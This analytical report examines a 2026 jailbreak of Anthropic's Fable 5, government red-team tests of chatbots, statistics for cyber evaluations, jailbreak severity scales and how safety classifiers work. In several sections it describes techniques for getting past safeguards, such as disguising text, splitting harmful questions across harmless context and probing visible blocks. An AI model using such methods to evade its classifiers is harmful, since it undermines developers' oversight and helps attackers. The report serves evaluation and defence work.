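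People also read too much into a score of zero. If a model fails all 30 runs, its true success rate could still be about 10%. A model with that rate would fail 30 runs in a row with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so at the usual 5% threshold, 30 failures barely rule out a rate of 10% and do not rule out 9%.

Attackers can try repeatedly, so an attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. If attempts are cheap and a working exploit is easy to recognise, a model that succeeds 10% of the time may be nearly as useful to an attacker as one that succeeds 90% of the time. Auditors should therefore report the average cost of a success along with the success rate.

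Extra runs of the same tasks also don't show how a model would do on tasks that the testers left out. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, published statistical guidance on this in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* explains that accuracy on a fixed set of questions can differ from accuracy on similar questions in general, and that evaluators should make clear which one they are estimating. If testers run ten programs 20 times each, they have 200 runs but only ten programs. In the extreme case, where a model always succeeds on some programs and always fails on the others, testers learn no more about other programs from the 200 runs than from one run of each. To learn whether an ability is general, they should add programs before they add repeats.

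Some gaps between models are too large to plausibly be luck, even in small samples. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software in the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The strongest models achieved the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

Other gaps are less certain. The two institutes also had models attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful models completed it in six and seven. If Kimi K3 and the model with six successes were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time. The test also cannot show which of the two leaders is better, since the 95% interval for the gap between them runs from roughly −32 to +52 percentage points.

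### Anthropic's cross-model tests

Anthropic first claimed on June 12 that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. It named only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In its June 30 post, Anthropic named eight models.

| Model | Developer | Found the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
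| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic gave the top three as examples of "many less capable models" that could identify the same vulnerabilities. It did not say whether it had tried the other five, or whether they had failed. It said every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. If these results are right, none of the outputs in the Amazon report was unique to Fable 5.

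The selection of models was reasonable because it covered three developers, included a Chinese model, and ranged from GPT-5.5 down to Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and did not publish the prompts, the tools it gave each model, the number of runs, the success rates or how it scored the answers. Without the success rates, readers can't tell whether a model that "could" produce the exploit did so every time or once in 50 attempts. Anthropic had some reason to keep the prompts private, because they might have helped people repeat the bypass, but run counts and success rates would have helped attackers very little.

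Anthropic also had an interest in the result. Developers usually want their models to look impressive, as DeepSeek presumably did when it chose its tests, but in June Anthropic needed Fable 5's outputs to look ordinary. That doesn't make its result wrong, and anyone with access to these models and the Amazon report could have caught a false claim. But Anthropic made every choice that affected the result, such as how long to keep trying with a model that failed at first.

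The bigger weakness is that the tasks were easy. If Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit code, that task cannot distinguish an ordinary model from one that outperforms nearly all human experts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what the technique might have obtained from Fable 5 on harder targets. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and Fortune drew a similar conclusion from Moussouris' account. To check this, auditors would need to try the technique on Fable 5 with tasks that Mythos 5 can solve and the reference models cannot. If Fable 5 failed those tasks, Anthropic's claim would be much stronger.

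Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the cross-model comparison, and Anthropic's account of CAISI's safeguard tests does not mention one. Moussouris gave Axios her view of Amazon's report, not results from her own tests. She said Amazon's researchers had also tried their tasks on Mythos and Opus models, so Amazon may already have had part of a comparison.

CAISI could have run the basic comparison while Fable 5 was offline, because Amazon's report recorded Fable 5's outputs and the eight other models were still in use. CAISI would have needed Fable 5 only to measure how reliably the technique worked and to try harder tasks.

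### CAISI's published comparisons

CAISI already had the staff and tests for such work. It had mostly used them to compare Chinese models with American ones, as President Trump's AI Action Plan instructed. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An audit of the Amazon technique could have used the same design, testing several models with that technique and the same set of requests.

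CAISI's next comparison, its December 2025 results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, gave less information about uncertainty because it reported scores without margins of error. On one cyber benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6%. On another, the order reversed, with GPT-5 at 73.5% and Opus 4 at 46.9%. Readers cannot tell whether Opus 4's 1.1-point lead on the first benchmark reflects a real difference.

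The GLM-5.2 evaluation of July 2026 did include margins. The table shows its two main cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8 and gives partial credit for progress toward turning a flaw into a working attack. CTF-Archive-Diamond draws on a collection of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench score (%) | CTF-Archive-Diamond score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
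| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

These margins are standard errors, so the 95% interval for each score extends about twice as far. The scores are relevant to the June dispute because an administration official had told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos. The ExploitBench results support that claim, since Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, scored well ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored about five points higher than Mythos Preview, but the 95% interval for that gap runs from roughly −3 to +13 points, so the two models may be equally good at them. Neither benchmark shows what the Amazon technique could get from Fable 5 with its classifiers on, because CAISI tested the models without their outer safeguards.

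The margins for ExploitBench probably also understate the uncertainty. They look too small to account for how a model would do on flaws other than the 41 in the benchmark. GLM-5.2's score also rose from 21.4% to 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, a change of more than two standard errors, perhaps because the testers had changed their set-up. A change of that size would not affect the large gaps in the table, but it is about as big as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

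To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that education researchers developed for exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of success. Such a score is useful for tracking general progress but less useful in a dispute over one kind of output, because a model can make up for weak hacking skills with good mathematics. CAISI's separate score for cyber tasks avoids that problem but still averages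 over many hacking skills.

CAISI is not neutral either. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and Lutnick presented its 2025 DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In June 2026, an audit of Fable 5 would have required CAISI to check Lutnick's own decision. Choosing the tasks in advance makes the result harder to bias, and a partner outside the department, such as UK AISI in the Kimi K3 tests, could object if someone tried.

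### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the public versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on November 18. MeriTalk reports that investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* adds that the investigators tested each platform only once.

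Safeguards on all four platforms responded in some way, such as by refusing requests or removing information. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and within 12 hours each platform had supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. The plans still contained errors, including inaccurate maps and an attack date on which the expected event was not taking place, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

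Anthropic objected that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons among the platforms. GAO agreed. The platforms had different scenarios, so a difference between a platform in the bombing scenario and one in the grid scenario could have come from either the platform or the topic. Random assignment kept investigators from choosing which platform got the harder scenario, but it could not make the scenarios equally hard.

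Platforms in the same scenario were no easier to rank, because both eventually gave the information. One success in one attempt is compatible with any true success rate above about 5%. GAO could not have ranked the platforms by speed either because, as it acknowledged, the time needed varied with the topic and the user's experience. The type of account may also affect the results. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it moderates users differently and considers paid American accounts, the kind GAO used, less risky than free or foreign ones.

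One success per platform was enough for GAO to show that safeguards can fail, so it did not need to rank the platforms. Showing how much the platforms helped is harder. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from that of the investigators, who had drawn on outside sources and their own experience. Anthropic pointed out that nobody had attempted the same tasks without AI, so GAO could not measure how much the platforms added. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. In its summary, however, GAO claimed that the platforms produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months," which may well be true but which it did not test.

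The companies could not easily check the findings because GAO, for fear of helping attackers, withheld its prompts and did not say which platform had produced which result. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Outsiders had the same difficulty checking Anthropic's own June comparison. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model. It reported that the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

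An earlier investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, was better suited to ranking chatbots. They ran 18 scenarios on ten chatbots in November and December 2025, according to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. The testers posed as 13-year-olds and collected more than 700 responses, or about 70 per chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. ASIS International reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. With about 70 responses each, chance could explain the gap between Perplexity and Meta AI, but not the much larger gap between Perplexity and Claude. These tests mainly measured whether a chatbot would help, while GAO also checked whether the help would work, which takes much longer.

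To rank its four platforms, GAO would have had to try both scenarios on each of them several times. Ten attempts per combination would mean 80 tests instead of four. At up to 12 hours each, these could take 960 hours, not counting the time needed to check the plans, and would still reveal only large differences between platforms.

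## What a comparison justifies

Anthropic defends Fable 5 on grounds of marginal risk. It argues that taking away one model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help from other public models. Even if all of Anthropic's test results are right, that conclusion depends on several further assumptions.

### The marginal-risk argument

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. An attacker can get the same output from another model or tool.
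2. The substitute costs the attacker about as much money, time and skill.
3. Attackers who lose the first model would switch to the substitute.
4. The substitute will stay available.
5. The restriction would block little else that is dangerous.

Conclusion: restricting the first model prevents little harm.

The argument is strongest when the output is narrow and an open-weight model can produce it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that nobody can withdraw such a model, so the fourth premise is almost certain. Kimi K2.7 is therefore the most important model in Anthropic's June comparison, since Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes it as open-source. GPT-5.5 is weaker support because OpenAI could tighten its filters at any time. The four members of Congress who wrote to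 Lutnick asked specifically about open-weight models that remained unrestricted.

How much harm counts as "little" depends on the starting point. In the earlier high-risk example, a flaw caused expected harm of 900 a day, a shutdown cost 30 a day, and a patch cost 3 and prevented 80% of the harm. Suppose nine in ten attackers would switch to another model and do just as much damage with it. Only 90 of the 900 then depends on the restricted model. A shutdown would still prevent more harm than it costs, but the patch is now the better choice, because it leaves 18 of the 90 and costs 3, for a total of 21 against the shutdown's 30. If 99 in 100 attackers would switch, the shutdown costs far more than it prevents, while the patch remains slightly better than doing nothing. A harsh measure therefore stops being justified at a lower rate of switching than a cheap one.

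### Objections to the argument

Every developer can justify a new model by comparing it with the last release, but small increases in harm compound. If each new model adds 5% to the harm that attackers can already do, the total is more than two and a half times as high after 20 releases, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. OpenAI's policy already leaves room for this reasoning. According to The Hacker News' *New Reports Uncover Jailbreaks, Unsafe Code, and Data Theft Risks* (2025), the company's rules for testing dangerous capabilities let it change its requirements for its own models if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections.

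Defenders of the argument can reply that marginal risk measures what restricting one model would achieve, not how much total risk a society should accept. A regulator can track the total separately by comparing each new model both with today's tools and with those that existed on a fixed date, such as January 2026. If the total becomes too high, restricting only the newest model still achieves little, and the regulator needs a rule that applies to all models. Developers have not settled which baseline to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called this "an open question" in *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

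A matched output is also weak evidence about a model's other abilities. It is fair to expect officials who fear some other ability to name it and test for it, but this takes time, and until they have done it they don't know whether the fifth premise is true. This objection is strongest in the June case, because Anthropic's tasks were too easy to show what else the jailbreak might unlock.

Two models that can do the same task may still differ in speed and price, and speed can decide whether an attack works. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a short time to work out the flaw and exploit it. The research organisation Epoch AI reports on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could do this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. A model that needed a month for the same job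 would be nearly useless to an attacker if the update arrived within a week.

The substitute model can be cheaper to use. UK AISI calculated that, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with $100 could attempt eight such tasks with Claude and more than 350 with DeepSeek. These figures use advertised prices, and UK AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. Auditors can address the price difference by including cost and time in the comparison, but Anthropic published neither in June.

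Finally, the reference model may be too dangerous. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, while the search on the other two models had found none after more than $14,200. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques, so a determined attacker might do better. It published the results four weeks after Fable 5 returned, so it probably tested the version with the new classifier.

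If attackers can easily misuse Grok, it is hardly reassuring that Fable 5 offers the same help. But that is also a poor reason to restrict Fable 5 alone, since the comparison suggests that Grok needs attention first. The problem is harder to fix when the substitute is open-weight, because no government can make the developer repair every copy once the weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, blocked neither exploit development nor offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

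### How long a restriction could matter

A restriction on a closed model loses most of its value once an equally capable open-weight model appears. Several organisations have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
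| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of general abilities | 4 months on average since January |

UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. It considers the result from the simulated networks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The lag applies only to the best open-weight models. On the main simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading model for cyber tasks even when it was new.

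These figures allow a rough calculation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It assumes that their underlying model was the most capable in the world when Anthropic released it on June 9, and that open-weight developers would take as long to match it as they took to match earlier models. It also assumes that no rival would release an equally capable closed model with weaker safeguards before then, and that nobody would steal the weights. An open-weight equivalent would appear on October 9, 2026 with a four-month lag, or on January 9, 2027 with a seven-month lag. A restriction starting on June 12 could therefore have mattered for about 17 to 30 weeks. The order lasted 18 days, or between 9% and 15% of that time.

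The earlier date already looks wrong. In mid-October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was at the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. That was April at the latest, before Fable 5 existed.

The measured lag does not show how long open-weight models will take to catch up with the newest closed model, partly because researchers measure it by looking backwards. They take a new open-weight model and find the oldest closed model that was at least as good. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index and so matched a GPT model from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index, and the 3.4-month lag does not show how long open-weight developers would need to reach that score. If a closed model makes an unusually large jump, catching up will take longer than the measured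 lag. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to eight points on its own index, or two points a month. If open-weight models kept gaining at that rate, they would need eight months to catch a model 16 points ahead. UK AISI likewise cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's general index, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. However, private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside companies, which may serve degraded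 versions.

If Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the specific outputs in the Amazon report, the lead time for those outputs had already run out by June 12. The 17 to 30 weeks apply only to the stronger abilities that officials feared the jailbreak might unlock. UK AISI describes such a period as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get equally good open ones. The June order worked against this by cutting off Anthropic's Glasswing partners from Mythos 5 for two weeks. A government that wants to give defenders time should let them keep their access. It should also review any restriction when a comparable open-weight model comes out, because the restriction then prevents much less but is just as disruptive.

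### Four criteria for scoring a jailbreak

Officials and developers also need a way to say how serious a particular jailbreak is. On June 30 Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and in July it published an early version. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other public models. The score is highest if it helps experts and not only novices. It is lower if many of the outputs are wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
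- Breadth: how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. It scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential.

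The sum of the scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but cannot lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the model has revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

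The level changes over time because capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a very similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that it scores each of four criteria from zero to three. Capability gain and scope (Anthropic's breadth) measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Two invented cases show how the scores work:

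- Case A: a trick that anyone can look up lets a beginner automate an attack on one old flaw. Free tools can already carry out the same attack.
- Case B: after a very expensive search with privileged access, experts get a model to find unknown flaws and to write malware, almost as well as it would without safeguards. They have to guide it at every step.

| Criterion | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
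| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Simple sum | 6 | 6 |

Simple addition would rate the two cases as equally serious, although Case A gives attackers nothing new and Case B could lead to major attacks. The Forum avoids this by using capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum rating, so Case A should end up at the bottom of the scale and Case B well above it. Anthropic's rule of stopping at zero has the same effect on Case A.

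The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of test tasks. Testers who try a jailbreak only on easy tasks will find no capability gain, even if it might unlock a large one on harder tasks. On Anthropic's account of June, the Amazon jailbreak would be CJS-0, but that rating is convincing only if the testers also tried tasks that the reference models fail.

### When developers write the scale

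Kumari, in *Explained*, reported the release of the Forum's framework on November 9. The Forum was taking comments on it until December 21 and advised against relying on it before then. No government appears to have adopted it. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum and that the two schemes are strikingly similar, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the second.

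Techzine sees Anthropic as trying to write the rules for the whole industry. The company certainly has an interest in the result, because under its draft, and on its own evidence, the jailbreak that led to 18 days of lost business belongs in the lowest category. More generally, a developer benefits from a baseline that includes every weakly protected model on the market, since each one lowers the capability gain from jailbreaking the developer's own models. Tom's Hardware points out that a score of zero in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a score of zero in 2028. The objection about steadily rising risk therefore applies to the scale as well, although the Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful and need attention.

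Developers are well placed to write the first draft of a severity scale, because they see more jailbreaks than anyone else. Publishing the scale also makes it harder for them to change their standards later. If Anthropic calls one jailbreak minor because it works on a single flaw, it will have more difficulty calling a later one minor when it works on many. Before such scales existed, developers described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with its predecessor, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

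Who assigns the scores probably matters more than who wrote the criteria. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Outside researchers and public database maintainers can rate those flaws without the software maker's agreement. A government could treat jailbreaks the same way by accepting the four criteria but letting CAISI choose the reference models and tasks and assign the scores. The government should also decide for itself which score justifies which response. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but only once their severity is confirmed, and it doesn't say who would confirm it.

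FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, an alternative that no developer wrote, lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand. The standard is a fixed minimum, so a developer cannot pass by showing that a rival's model is worse.

### What different results support

If open-weight models or ordinary tools can produce the same output as quickly and cheaply, and the model has no advantage on harder tasks, the government has no good reason to act against the model. It can still warn the people who maintain the affected software, which helps no matter which model an attacker uses.

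A fix makes sense when the jailbreak adds modest capability, or when the harder tests are unfinished and the developer can easily block the technique. The model can stay in use in the meantime if the expected harm is small. The published evidence on the Amazon jailbreak supports this approach, along with quick tests on harder tasks.

If several closed models give the same dangerous output, officials should make the same demand of every developer concerned, with the same test and deadline. Otherwise, as FAR.AI puts it, "an attacker can simply move to the next one." Singling out one company would also penalise it because its flaw happened to be the one reported. Open-weight models are the main gap in this approach. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models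 does not yet cover them. Including them would also hinder defenders, since Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. A review can also change only what happens before a model is released.

A stricter measure, such as suspending the model or limiting it to approved users, requires evidence that the jailbreak reliably produces dangerous outputs that no other available model or tool can match. Nobody published such evidence in June. The justification is stronger if the technique works on many targets, is easy to find and has no quick fix. Case B above would qualify on capability gain and scope, but the technique is so hard to find and use that officials might have time to let the developer fix the problem first, unless the technique appeared on a public forum.

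## How safety classifiers work and what they cost

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier in response to the Amazon jailbreak. Much of the published evidence on such classifiers also comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that they stop attackers and rarely hinder customers.

### One request, step by step

When a user pastes a program into Fable 5 and asks it to find security flaws, the request goes through up to two stages of checking, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

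A simple detector called a probe screens all traffic. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes large sets of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. If the score is low, the user gets Fable 5's answer. If it is high, a separate AI model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful cyber requests also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores and compares the result with a threshold.

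Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the formula for a similar system that Anthropic built for an earlier model:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A positive score means the exchange is probably harmful, and a negative one means it is probably harmless. Suppose the probe gives the user's request a 2 and the classifier gives it a −1. The final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. Fable 5 answers the request if the threshold is 1, but the system blocks it if the threshold is 0.5.

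When a classifier blocks Fable 5 from answering in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Software that connects directly to Fable 5 receives a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has chosen to have Opus 4.8 answer.

These notices also help attackers, who can change their wording and see whether the block disappears. Anthropic at first hid a set of safeguards meant to stop people using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2026), it said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust," while hidden ones could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. It called the decision to hide them the wrong tradeoff, apologised and made them visible two days after the launch.

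### Checking requests and checking answers

A classifier can check the request, the answer or both. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a separate classifier for each. The input classifier read the whole request before the model replied. The output classifier updated its score after every token and cut the answer off as soon as the score passed a threshold. Checking answers catches dangerous responses to requests that look innocent, while checking requests helps stop users from asking for the answer in a code that the output classifier cannot recognise.

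Both classifiers can fail because each processes only half of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could hide a harmful question inside a longer harmless text, or obtain an answer that looked harmless without the question. The researchers therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Testers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the new classifier as in the old pair, but it cost 50% more to run.

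Disguising text to get past a classifier can also make the model less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly under normal conditions, 49% with one type of disguise and 32% with another. Attackers who rely on such disguises may get poorer help than ordinary customers. The gap between the two disguises suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

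### How developers train a classifier

A classifier learns from examples labelled as harmful or harmless. Sharma and colleagues generated most of theirs from a "constitution", a written list of what the classifier should allow and block. Their example for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training wrote both harmful and harmless requests and answers. The researchers then translated and reworded them, added known jailbreaks to some, and had a model invent new attacks. They also included harmless examples from contractors to teach the classifier what normal use looks like.

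Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers in a similar way. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model takes many steps by itself, because it considers such tasks the main route to widespread abuse.

When a classifier is trained from written rules, its developer can change what it blocks by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology classifier, which blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) that it spent several weeks describing harmless uses in more detail and asking experts for comments. In the company's own tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says the classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research questions. The company did not publish how many the classifier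 misses, so readers cannot tell whether the new version also lets more harmful requests through.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks many more harmless requests than harmful ones. In an invented example, users send 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests blocks 990 of them. If it also blocks 1% of the harmless requests, it produces about 100,000 false positives (harmless requests that are blocked), and only about one blocked request in 100 is harmful. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, and about one blocked request in 11 is harmful.

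Better training can reduce false positives while the classifier still catches 99% of attacks. Raising the threshold also reduces them and is quicker, but the classifier then misses more attacks. The table shows how this might work for the same 10 million requests, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | False-positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
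|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 10 | about 100,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 50 | about 10,000 |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 200 | about 1,000 |

Raising the threshold from low to middle avoids blocking about 90,000 harmless requests but lets 40 more harmful ones through. This is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is less than about 2,250 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Raising the threshold from middle to high avoids blocking only about 60 harmless requests for each extra harmful one missed. The right threshold therefore depends on what an attacker could do with an answer, and a developer might reasonably set it lower for a more capable model.

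The table treats every request as separate, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attack that needed 20 different answers would take about 2,000 attempts on average, giving the developer many chances to notice. But attempts are not independent, because a wording that works once will often work again, so Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks. They argued that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to almost every question along the way.

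### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it considers probably harmless. This practice, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, catches some harmful requests that the classifiers would otherwise miss. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A safety margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks. If a classifier starts blocking well before requests become dangerous, a jailbreak that gets slightly past it may unlock only a harmless task. Without the margin, the same jailbreak would unlock something dangerous. The margin gives little protection against a universal jailbreak, which unblocks dangerous requests as well.

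Anthropic classifies the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor. This is plausible for finding flaws in code but less obviously right for the exploit code. Anthropic itself decides where the margin ends and real danger begins, so its classification is not independent evidence that the jailbreak was harmless.

A large margin also allows an earlier launch. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. But launching earlier leaves users whose work falls inside the margin with a less useful model. At launch, a biologist would have found Fable 5 almost useless for work, though a novelist might never have noticed the classifiers.

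### Tests on weapons questions

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their 2025 system. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but none got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

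One participant appeared to succeed, but had benefited from a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. A regulator should therefore test the whole product, because an accurate classifier is of little use if the surrounding software does not stop the answer.

The prototype blocked far too many harmless requests for normal use, so the researchers built an improved version focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests, it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts not seen in training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The refusal rate on Anthropic's Claude.ai service rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. The hired testers had attacked only the prototype, so the study did not show that one system could be both practical and resistant to human attackers.

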